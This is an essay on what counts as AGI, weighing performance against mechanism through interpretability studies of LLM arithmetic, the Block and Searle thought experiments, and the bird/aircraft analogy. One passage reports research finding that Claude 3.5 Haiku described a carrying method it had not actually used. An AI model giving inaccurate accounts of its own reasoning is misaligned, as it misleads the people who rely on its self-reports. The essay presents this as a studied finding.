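A language model that can add learned its method in training, so researchers have to look for that method afterwards. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. They replaced part of the network with an approximate substitute whose units, called features, often respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. Then they traced how the features influenced one another.

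"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that a language model used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to produce 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

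When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. That method is a good way to add, but the model had not used it. The researchers traced this conversation too and found the same two paths behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

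The substitute network is imperfect, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they checked their findings by changing features and watching the output. In one check, the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year was 1995, and the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active although the text contained no plus sign. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which strongly suggests that the feature was helping to add.

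Another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, uses something closer to clock arithmetic, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model represents a number by its position on several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* sits at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*, so numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by *T* share a point. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 36 and 46 coincide. To add two numbers, you add their angles and ignore complete turns.

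The following table works the sum on the six circles that the researchers could reliably detect when the model did ordinary addition.

| Period of the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Total | Position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | 19 | 35 | 15 |
| 50 | 36 | 9 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

The largest circle alone would be enough if the model could read it exactly. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a companion article from Goodfire, the AI company behind the study, suggests that large circles are imprecise. The number 95 lies very close to 94 and 96 on the circle with period 100, and the small circles help the model tell them apart. If this is right, Llama's method resembles Claude's, which combines a rough size with an exact last digit, though the two teams used different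 tools on different models.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. They fall into groups that each handle a different period. The model also uses these neurons for dates. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from that question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or occasionally 114. They could also change its answers by moving the positions on the circles, but only by enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size. Goodfire therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

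Researchers disagree somewhat about how to describe the procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already proposed that Llama 3.1 8B and two older models add by rotation. In their account, the models place numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. Nikankin and colleagues, who had studied the same three models, instead described a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons.

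The models' performance was much easier to establish than their mechanisms. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested Llama on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 98.0% right. The younger adults in Artemenko and Avcil's study got 91% of their two-digit additions and subtractions right and took about 3.7 seconds on each. The problems differed, so the seven-point gap means little, but the model adds about as accurately as people do in their heads. Researchers could establish this before they knew how the model added, which is a good practical reason to judge performance separately from mechanism.

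### A machine that only looks up answers

A harder case for the argument is a machine that has no procedure for adding and instead looks up stored answers. To cover every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, it would need only 10,000 entries. It would score 100% on Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, beating Llama, but it would have no answer to 100 + 1.

For numbers of up to ten digits, the table would need 10²⁰ entries, one for each pair, because each number has 10¹⁰ possible values. At five bytes per answer, the table would fill 500 million one-terabyte drives, and a computer that wrote a billion entries a second would take more than 3,000 years to complete it. Someone who adds in columns needs to know only the 100 sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying.

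Because of this difference in size, a performance test can reveal something about a machine's mechanism. Even a table with a trillion entries would cover only one in 100 million ten-digit sums. If a pocket-sized machine gets a few randomly chosen sums right, you can be practically certain, without opening it, that it is calculating. A fixed list of published questions doesn't give you that assurance, because the machine could have stored the answers.

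The philosopher Ned Block applied the same idea to conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers storing every sensible conversation that would fit into, say, an hour. When a judge typed a remark, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with it and type the next line. After the judge's reply, it would find one that began with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass Turing's imitation game, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

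Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only ten sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a 100-turn conversation could go 10¹⁰⁰ different ways, and the observable universe has only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, but he was asking what "intelligent" means, and for that question the machine only needs to be possible in principle.

If Block's machine could also do everything else that people's minds can do, it would count as AGI under a strict performance definition. Defenders of the definition should probably accept this. The word "intelligence" would be a poor fit for one imaginary machine, but the classification of machines that people could build wouldn't change, because any machine small enough to exist has to get most of its answers by some method that works for cases nobody stored.

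### The Chinese room

John Searle's objection is that running a program can't be enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to send back, identifying them only by shape. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what the questions or answers mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also manipulates symbols by their form.

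The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. His critics respond that there might be understanding in his head that he isn't aware of. This seems strange, but the scenario is also strange, because it requires a man to memorize enough rules to discuss anything in perfect Chinese.

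The definition of AGI doesn't depend on whether Searle is right. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so its performance at answering questions isn't in dispute. Someone could agree with him completely and still think that AGI is possible, or that it already exists. Meeting the definition also wouldn't show that a system was conscious.

Searle would have objected to the premise that nobody denies that a calculator adds. He thought people say an adding machine "knows how" to add only as a figure of speech, because the numerals mean something to its users but nothing to the machine. It is reasonable to say that adding requires understanding what numbers are, in which case a shopkeeper adds and the cash register is a tool for doing it. But the shopkeeper still trusts the register's total, and the argument about AGI depends only on that total being right.

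In everyday use, "understanding" can also refer to performance. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands carrying in addition might ask her to explain it, find the mistake in someone else's sum, or add hours and minutes, where you carry at 60. These are cognitive tasks, and a machine that failed them would fall short of people who can do them. The definition covers understanding only in this sense.

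Mechanism is still hard to ignore when the task is to describe one's own thinking. Burnell and colleagues, who cite Marr for their focus on performance, include metacognition among their ten abilities, and it covers what a system knows about its own cognitive processes. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed at this when it said it had carried the 1. To establish that its account was wrong, researchers had to look inside the model and find out what it had actually done.

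People may also misreport how they do arithmetic, so it would be unfair to hold machines to a higher standard. If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, adults who say they remember that 2 + 3 = 5 are counting without noticing, and their reports are as false as the model's. Ashkenazi and Najjar had no independent way to check their students' reports. A fair test would compare how often people and machines describe their own methods correctly, but this is hard to measure in people.

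### The cases nobody tested

The most serious objection to judging performance apart from mechanism is practical, because testers can try only a sample of tasks and the mechanism determines what happens on the rest. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in "radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. Two systems with the same test score may therefore behave very differently on tasks outside the test.

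For example, a language model that adds numbers without written working has to write the leftmost digit of the sum first, although the carries come from the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that several open models handle this by estimating the carry from only the digits one place to the right.

The hundreds and tens digits are enough to find the first digit of 147 + 293. The tens digits, 4 and 9, add up to 13, so they carry into the hundreds whatever the units are, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The units do carry here, since 7 + 5 = 12, and the answer is 402. A system that can't use the units digits has to guess whether the answer begins with 3 or 4.

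To test this explanation, Baeumel and colleagues wrote sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carrying. Mistral-7B, one of the models, got every sum right when the tens digits alone were enough to produce a carry. It got 77% right when the carry had to pass from the units through the tens, and 71% right when the tens digits added up to 9 and the units produced no carry. Some of the errors looked like near misses, such as 391 instead of 401 for 246 + 155.

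The theory also predicts that adding more numbers will lower accuracy, because larger carries are possible and more totals become ambiguous. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a system with one digit of lookahead should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 88% with four. These figures assume that every possible total of the tens digits is equally likely. With random digits, the total is 9 in a tenth of two-number sums, and the predictions should be about 95% and 85%. Mistral's 94% on two numbers fits well. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8%, which is too high for pure guessing in the ambiguous cases, so it must have had some other information about the carry. The theory seems broadly right but incomplete.

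A tester who happened to choose sums in which the tens digits never made 9 would get almost perfect results from both Mistral and a calculator, and would have no reason to expect Mistral to fail on 147 + 255. Someone who knew Mistral's mechanism could predict that failure without running a single sum. Similarly, Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama was asked questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, it often computed the correct total, 30, and then converted it to the wrong month. The wrong answer alone would not reveal which of the two steps had failed.

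AGI covers far more tasks than anyone could test. A test with thousands of questions is a tiny sample even of ten-digit addition, and the cognitive tasks people do are much more varied. On this view, evaluators who ignore a system's mechanism will keep being surprised by failures they could have foreseen.

A failure nobody has tested for is still a failure of performance. The definition requires a machine to match people across the range of tasks, including those nobody has tested, so Mistral's wrong answer to 147 + 255 counts as a failure even if nobody ever asks the question. Mechanism is therefore evidence about performance but not part of what AGI means, just as a patient's cholesterol level can help a doctor predict a heart attack but isn't part of what a heart attack is.

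This reply succeeds as a defense of the definition, and it fits how Baeumel and colleagues worked. They examined the models' internal states, formed a theory, used it to choose difficult sums, and then confirmed the weakness by marking the answers. Without knowing the mechanism, they would have needed either luck or many more sums to find the weakness.

A humanlike mechanism does not guarantee good performance either, since a person who carries in the usual way can still forget the 1. Models can also avoid this weakness by writing out the columns from right to left or using a calculator program, because they then have no need to look ahead. Still, anyone who wants to declare that a machine has reached AGI, or to rely on it for work it has not been tested on, has good reason to study its mechanism as well as its scores. Brain emulation, by contrast, aims to reproduce the mechanism itself and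 uses behavior as evidence that the copy is faithful.

### What a calculator can't show

A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but about as narrow as a machine can be. Students in Ashkenazi and Najjar's study got only about three quarters of the sums that required carrying right, even with no time limit, while a cheap calculator adds ten-digit numbers instantly and almost never makes a mistake. The comparison shows that one cognitive task can be done without a brain's mechanism, but not that every task can, let alone that a single machine could do them all.

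Addition is also an unusually easy task to judge. Marr could state in a few lines what a cash register should compute, and every sum has one right answer. A good condolence letter or a well-designed hospital ward has no such specification. People can still judge these by their results, as they do when a person produces them, but they will disagree more and take longer to find out who was right.

Finally, a calculator can add numbers, but someone has to notice that a situation calls for addition and decide which numbers to add. Claude 3.5 Haiku did some of this when it completed the *Polymer* citation, where the text contained no instruction to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it recognized the need for a sum to future research. A cash register can't do this. If the cashier rings up 36 and 59 but the second item belongs to the next customer, the register will still show 95.

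## The comparison with aircraft: must a thinking machine copy the brain?

People who think a single machine could match human performance on all cognitive tasks without working like a brain often compare it to an aircraft. An airliner doesn't flap its wings, yet it carries hundreds of people faster than any bird can fly. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) gives a recent version of the comparison, with programs that play Go or predict protein structures in place of the airliner.

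The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, just as brains prove that general intelligence is possible.
- Engineers achieved flight by solving the problems of lift, power and control with whatever worked, not by copying birds.
- People can specify intelligence, like flight, by what it achieves.
- Therefore, a generally intelligent machine need not copy the brain.

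Hardly anyone disputes that birds show flight to be physically possible and that brains show the same for general intelligence. Brooks remarks that Lord Kelvin can't have meant it literally when he declared heavier-than-air flight impossible, because he knew that birds could fly. People are a similar counterexample to the claim that no physical thing could be generally intelligent, unless thinking happens somewhere other than in the brain.

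Even if all the premises are true, flight is only one example, and in other cases engineers have done well by copying nature closely. In 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly began selling insulin made by bacteria but identical to human insulin, as an alternative to insulin from pigs and cows. Copying made sense because insulin has to fit a receptor in the human body, whereas a wing only has to push on air. The argument therefore depends on whether intelligence, like flight, can be achieved without closely copying the biological original.

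### Turing's game and the test for flight

The comparison became popular as an attack on Alan Turing's imitation game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Most readers take him to mean that the machine should pass for a human, and they call this version the Turing test. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

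Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so different from what a person does that it would lose the imitation game. He thought this objection was strong but didn't need an answer if someone could build a machine that played well. Success would be good evidence of thinking, even though failure wouldn't rule it out.

Blay Whitby and Masoud Yazdani compared AI to artificial flight in *Building Birds out of Beer Cans* (1987). Whitby later argued that the Turing test had distracted AI researchers just as imitating birds had distracted would-be aviators. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) turns the comparison into a parable. On a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls, two philosophers try to define flying. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that.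 Neither is staying up, because balloons do that, or having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. The philosophers give up and invent the Seagull Test. They watch a real seagull and a machine on two radar screens, and the machine passes if they can never tell which is which. Jet airplanes and helicopters fail, as do bats and hummingbirds. French concludes that the philosophers have a test for flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull", and that Turing's test is similarly limited to human intelligence.

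French also thought that a machine could pass Turing's test only if it had experienced the world as people do. An interrogator could ask it to rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear and for a glamorous film star, or to rate dry leaves as hiding places. French underestimated how much of this kind of knowledge a machine could pick up from text. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with five-minute conversations. When the language model GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. By November an article in *Nature* was saying that language models had killed the test, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025). French also wanted to compare how many milliseconds the players took to recognize words, which would have been harder for a machine to pass.

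In the best-known attack, *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complain that the game rewards pretending. The winner of one contest based on it sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative, well-written paragraphs. A machine that was brilliant at arithmetic would have to hide the fact, which Hayes and Ford compare to gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane. They describe a "Turing Test for flight", in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a bird by its flight alone, and say that no aircraft will pass it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig similarly observe in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that fly "so exactly like pigeons that they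 can fool even other pigeons".

All these writers mainly objected to imitating behavior. A machine could pass the Seagull Test whatever its internal mechanism, because the philosophers see only dots on a radar screen. Today's argument is about mechanism, so it needs separate support. The two arguments are easy to confuse because early aviators tried to copy both the bird's body and its way of flying.

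Unlike people who make the comparison today, Hayes and Ford also concluded that AI should stop aiming at human-like ability altogether. There is no shortage of humans, they write, and "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless". They thought AI should amplify people's minds as hydraulic machines amplify their muscles. Critics called the expert systems of the time idiot savants because they worked only in their own field. Hayes and Ford replied that this is no criticism of most machines, and that they looked forward to owning several such machines for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns.

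This is a case for narrow AI, and people who now use the flight comparison to defend AGI have kept the premises but changed the goal. The definition of AGI avoids half of the criticism, because a machine can match human performance without passing for a person or hiding how good it is at arithmetic. But the definition still takes its list of tasks from what people can do, which is like requiring an aircraft to do everything a bird can do. Hayes and Ford would ask why anyone wants such a machine. One answer is that skilled people are in short supply. Patients can wait months to see a medical specialist, for example. Another is that, with a set of specialized tools, someone still has to choose between them and deal with whatever none of them covers.

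### What aviators learned from birds

In the popular story, people tried for centuries to fly by flapping wings, and succeeded only when they stopped copying birds. Much of this is true. In the Middle Ages, a few men died jumping from towers in homemade wings. According to *The Achievement of Flight* (2003), a chapter in a NASA history of aerodynamics, the materials for something like a hang glider had existed for thousands of years, and one of the main reasons flight took so long was the belief that people had to imitate birds.

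The English landowner George Cayley made the crucial break from copying birds in about 1799, when he began to treat lift, propulsion and control as separate problems that separate parts of a machine could solve. A bird's wings do all three jobs. Cayley's small glider of 1804 had a fixed wing to hold it up and a tail to keep it steady, and he left propulsion for later because no engine was light enough.

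But the German engineer Otto Lilienthal spent over 20 years studying birds, especially white storks, before he flew. *From Lilienthal to the Wrights* (Lukasch, 2003) describes how Lilienthal and his brother measured the forces on artificial wings and found that curved ones worked better than flat ones. He published the results in 1889 as *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. His first successful glides, in 1891, covered about 80 feet, and he later reached about 800. (Hayes and Ford date his gliders to 1880, about a decade too early.) On August 9, 1896, he lost control of a glider and crashed, and died the next day, according to the Science Museum Group's *Lilienthal, Otto 1848*.

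Lilienthal's mistakes don't fit the popular story well. He did intend to propel his aircraft by flapping, which was a dead end. But his method of steering killed him. He swung his body and legs to shift the glider's center of gravity, and Wilbur Wright thought this was a mistake because birds had a better method.

In May 1900 Wright wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer who corresponded with aviators around the world. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* describes buzzards he had watched recover after a gust tipped them over, seemingly by twisting the tips of their wings. If the rear edge of the right wing tip goes up and the left one goes down, the right wing loses lift and the left gains it, so the bird rolls to the right like "an animated windmill". Wright planned to use the same principle in a glider with two wings, one above the other. He suggested that Chanute make a square cardboard tube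 and treat two of its sides as the wings, to see how they could twist without losing their stiffness.

His brother Orville later played down the birds. According to a page of quotations titled *Orville Wright*, he said that learning the secret of flight from a bird was like learning the secret of magic from a magician, because you notice things only once you know the trick. Wilbur's letter is better evidence of his thinking at the time, since he wrote it more than three years before the brothers' first powered flight. But Orville had a point, because Lilienthal watched storks for decades and still steered with his legs. Wilbur knew what to look for because he had decided that balance was the main problem. In a later lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he said that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines, and that once someone solved balance and steering, "the age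 of flying machines will have arrived".

The Wrights also used many things that no bird has, most obviously a propeller turned by an engine. Hayes and Ford add launch catapults and vertical fins. Over the following decades, designers dropped much of what they had taken from birds. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* describes how nearly all aircraft until late in the First World War had thin wings with a hollowed underside, like a bird's. These wings had no room for a strong beam inside, so they needed struts and wires to hold them up, which slowed the aircraft. Designers later found that wings with a flat underside worked at least as well and could be thick enough to support themselves. Hinged flaps called ailerons replaced wing twisting, which had worked only on thin, flexible wings.

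The premise that engineers succeeded by not copying birds is therefore only partly true. Birds suggested the curved wing and the method of staying level, both of which helped people fly. Copying hindered designers when they kept a feature without knowing its purpose. Hayes and Ford go too far when they write that nobody discovered the airfoil, the lift-producing shape of a wing, in nature. But they are right that explaining why the shape works took measurements on artificial wings. Designers could then keep the useful features and discard the rest.

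### What AI took from brains

Neural networks have a similar history. The artificial neuron of 1943 simplified a real one, and the networks that made computers good at recognizing pictures drew partly on research on cats. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in cats' visual cortex. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, while others responded to an edge at that angle anywhere in a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron (1980) imitated this arrangement by alternating layers modeled on the two kinds of cell, so that later layers respond to larger and more complicated shapes. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten zip codes.

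A convolutional network like LeCun's applies the same small set of weights to every part of the picture, so whatever it learns about edges in one corner works everywhere else. A brain can't do this, because the cells that deal with each part of the scene have their own connections. The design came from biology, but the engineers changed it to suit a computer.

In reward learning, the debt runs partly in the other direction. In 1988 Richard Sutton, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, published a general account of a method called temporal-difference learning. The system keeps an estimate, *V*, of how much reward is still to come. After each step it calculates an error:

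δ = *r* + γ*V*′ − *V*

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*′ is the new estimate of future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system then adjusts its estimates to reduce such errors.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and soon afterwards gets a drop of juice worth 1, and let γ be 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, the light raises its estimate from 0 to 1, which produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice then produces no error, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

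Wolfram Schultz had recorded monkeys' dopamine neurons in experiments of this kind. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the neurons followed the same pattern. At first they fired when the monkeys received unexpected juice. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice, and briefly stopped firing if the juice didn't come. Neuroscientists still argue about the details, but an algorithm had explained something in the brain that recordings alone had not. Hayes and Ford describe the same thing in aviation, where people could recognize a gull's wing as an airfoil once they knew what an airfoil was.

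The two inventions that language models depend on most have weaker links with the brain. Most networks learn by backpropagation, which corrects errors by sending them backward through the layers and multiplying them by the weight of each connection on the way. Real neurons mostly send signals in one direction, so to do the same, a brain would seem to need a second set of connections with exactly matching strengths. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, raised objections of this kind in 1989.

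The other invention is the transformer, a network design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in 2017 and first tested mainly on translation. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant every other available word is, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average information from all the words. Its inventors called this operation "attention", a term AI researchers had borrowed from psychology. But they chose the design largely because a computer can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas earlier networks had to take them in order, as a person listening to a sentence does.

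Transformers have since replaced many of the convolutional networks too. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. The convolutional structure, inspired by the cat's visual cortex, was most useful when data was scarce, much as the hollowed wing was most useful before people had worked out a better one.

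### Should AI borrow more?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a simpler method that relies on search or learning overtakes it as computers get cheaper. His examples include speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s. He thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated, so researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover those contents for itself.

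The essay is a strong argument against making a machine reason the way people think they reason, but a weaker one against learning from neuroscience, because a brain's way of learning might be the kind of general method Sutton wants. Temporal-difference learning, which he invented, has its roots in the study of animals. Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that human designers had built into convolutional networks the fact that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks' success was partly due to human insight. Results with transformers have since weakened that example, although people designed transformers too.

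Some researchers argue that AI should borrow more from biology. Demis Hassabis and three colleagues, in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), give the example of DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which stored its recent experiences and learned from them repeatedly. They link this to the way the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, seems to replay the day's events during rest. Anthony Zador and many colleagues argued in 2023 that AI should learn from animals' ability to move about and cope with the physical world. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as well as a real beaver does.

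The best evidence for their side is how little power and data brains need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A child of 13 has probably heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, roughly 100,000 times as many. Brains evidently have some way of learning from limited experience that language models lack, although evolution gave brains a head start and children learn from much more than words.

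None of this is evidence that a thinking machine must copy the brain. An airliner still flies even though it burns tons of fuel, and the definition of AGI likewise sets no limit on electricity or training data. Learning from little experience matters only when a task requires it, as designing the first dialysis ward does. If machines do badly at such tasks, the brain is an obvious place to look for ideas, but a machine that used a different solution would meet the definition just as well.

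### Flight had a theory

Banerjee raises a different objection. The laws of flight are well understood, whereas intelligence is tied up with goals, values and contexts. An engineer designing a wing can use a short formula for lift:

*L* = ½ρ*v*²*SC*

A wing's lift can be calculated from the density of the air, the wing's speed and area, and a number that reflects its shape and its angle to the air. The same formula applies to a stork and a Boeing. An aircraft can do without feathers because they affect lift only through these quantities. No comparable formula exists for intelligence, so nobody can say with the same confidence which features of the brain a thinking machine could do without.

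Hayes and Ford thought that computer science supplied the missing theory, and that a general science of computation would apply to brains and machines alike. But the theory of computation applies equally to a program that plays chess brilliantly and one that moves at random, so an engineer can't use it to explain why the first plays better.

One reply is that the Wrights didn't have much of a theory either and relied on good measurements. *The Achievement of Flight* traces the rule that force grows with the square of speed to the seventeenth century, but the number *C* had to come from experiments. When the brothers' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and tested up to 200 small model wings. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky developed a satisfactory mathematical account of where lift comes from only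 in the years around the brothers' first flight.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has progressed in much the same way. Researchers tried the transformer, found that it worked and made it bigger, without a theory of intelligence from which to derive it. They also have something like the Wrights' tables. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. If data and computing power are plentiful, the error is proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of weights, so doubling the size of the model cuts the error by about 5%.

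This reply shows that engineers can make progress without a theory of intelligence, and the systems that now write software and prove theorems are good evidence of that. But the comparison with aircraft still holds only in part. The Wrights could calculate before leaving home roughly how much weight a new glider would lift. Kaplan's rule predicts how well a larger model will guess the next word, but developers have to test the model to find out whether it can look after an old man or design a hospital ward.

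Brooks has another reason for doubting that flight is a good guide. Aviators in the 1890s had usable wings and nearly usable engines, so they lacked one big thing, control. He suspects that AI lacks at least a hundred such things. He later compared the AI of the day to early airplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (about 2020). Airplanes would keep improving and change the world, but nobody would ever reach the Moon in one, because that takes rockets.

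An airplane can't reach the Moon by climbing higher, because there is no air to fly on beyond the atmosphere. Brooks assumes that AI faces a similar barrier, which is what he needs to prove. A reader replied that AI might be more like the synthesis of organic molecules. Many people once thought this required a vital force, but chemists achieved it one compound at a time. Progress since 2020 favors the reader's comparison, because language models have gained one ability after another from designs that already existed when Brooks wrote. This doesn't prove that the remaining abilities will come the same way.

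### What birds can still do better

Hayes and Ford admit that artificial flight "both transcends and lags far behind natural flight". Airplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, but they doubt that one will ever land on the branch of a tree or scoop a swimming fish from the ocean. Brooks similarly writes that "a little more bird would not be all bad", since we still can't fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, and the machines that can take off and land almost anywhere are large and extremely noisy.

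Engineers have since built small drones that can perch. In 2021 William Roderick, Mark Cutkosky and David Lentink at Stanford University described a quadcopter that could land on branches with a pair of mechanical legs. The following year a European team reported a robot with flapping wings that could also perch on a branch. Both machines grip the branch with claws, and the Stanford team modeled their robot's legs on a peregrine falcon's. To match birds at this task, engineers went back to copying them, at least in part.

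Aviation shows that machines can far surpass nature on some tasks without copying it, but not that they can match nature on every task that way. In more than 120 years of powered flight, nobody has built an aircraft that does everything a bird can do, and airlines never needed one. AGI, however, requires a machine to match people across the range of cognitive tasks. The closest equivalent in aviation would be a single machine that could cross an ocean, hover at a flower, catch a fish and land on a twig.

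The writer Alexey Guzey makes fun of this standard in a 2022 essay, parts of which he had the language model GPT-3 write. He complains that no airplane has thrown a goat off a cliff, as an eagle can, and concludes that birds' jobs are safe. The joke works because aircraft transformed war and travel without meeting the standard. Narrow systems, or broad systems with a few persistent gaps, could similarly transform the economy without being AGI. But the joke doesn't show that the gaps are unimportant to the definition, since a machine that could do whatever birds do would have to be able to throw a goat off a cliff.

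Brooks accepts that a machine with human-level intelligence may not need to work much like a person, but he expects engineers to keep learning from people because they are the only example anyone has. He also thinks a machine that is too foreign will fail, because people have to understand it, and even like it, before they will let it into their lives.

His two imaginary jobs show where this matters. The machine that designs a dialysis ward can use any method to work out the traffic flow, and in that respect it resembles a wing. The robot that looks after an old man has to identify which things look red to him, which depends on human eyes and the light in the room. It has to predict what will frighten him, and he has to be able to predict what it will do. This part of the job is more like insulin, because it has to fit something in a human being. The robot needs an accurate model of how people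 see and feel, though it still doesn't need neurons, and its designers will probably have to study people to build that model.

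## What makes an ability general or narrow

People who call a machine "general" may mean that it can already do many tasks, or that it can learn tasks nobody prepared it for. Most adults are general in both ways, so the difference seldom matters when people describe one another. Machines are often much better at one than the other.

### Doing many tasks and learning new ones

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, compares two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes she needs, such as the way from her house to the hardware store, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual trips, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been.

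Suppose Alice memorizes the best route between every pair of 200 places, which makes 39,800 routes if each direction is counted separately. On the day Beth buys her map, she knows no routes, so Alice can do far more. After Beth has learned her map, the town closes a bridge. Beth crosses out one line, while Alice has to replace every route that used the bridge. If they both move again, Alice's routes will be useless, but Beth can learn another map.

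A neural network before training is an extreme version of Beth on her first day. It can't do anything useful yet, but with the right training it might learn chess or Polish. A trained language model whose weights no longer change is more like Alice. It can do thousands of tasks and even pick up a new one from examples in a conversation, but it doesn't store what it picked up in its weights. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of continual learning, or learning that accumulates as a system works, among the clear practical limitations of today's models. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, says that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

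Definitions of AGI differ in the kind of generality they require. In 2015 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan asked for a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI, largely because they could handle so many topics and tasks. François Chollet, another AI researcher, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance but not under one based on acquiring skills.

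To match human performance, a system must be able to learn new tasks as well as do existing ones, because learning is one of the things people do. An office system that handled every existing task perfectly but couldn't learn next year's accounting software would fall short of an ordinary clerk. Morris and colleagues argue that a system needs the ability to learn because nobody can prepare it in advance for every possible use.

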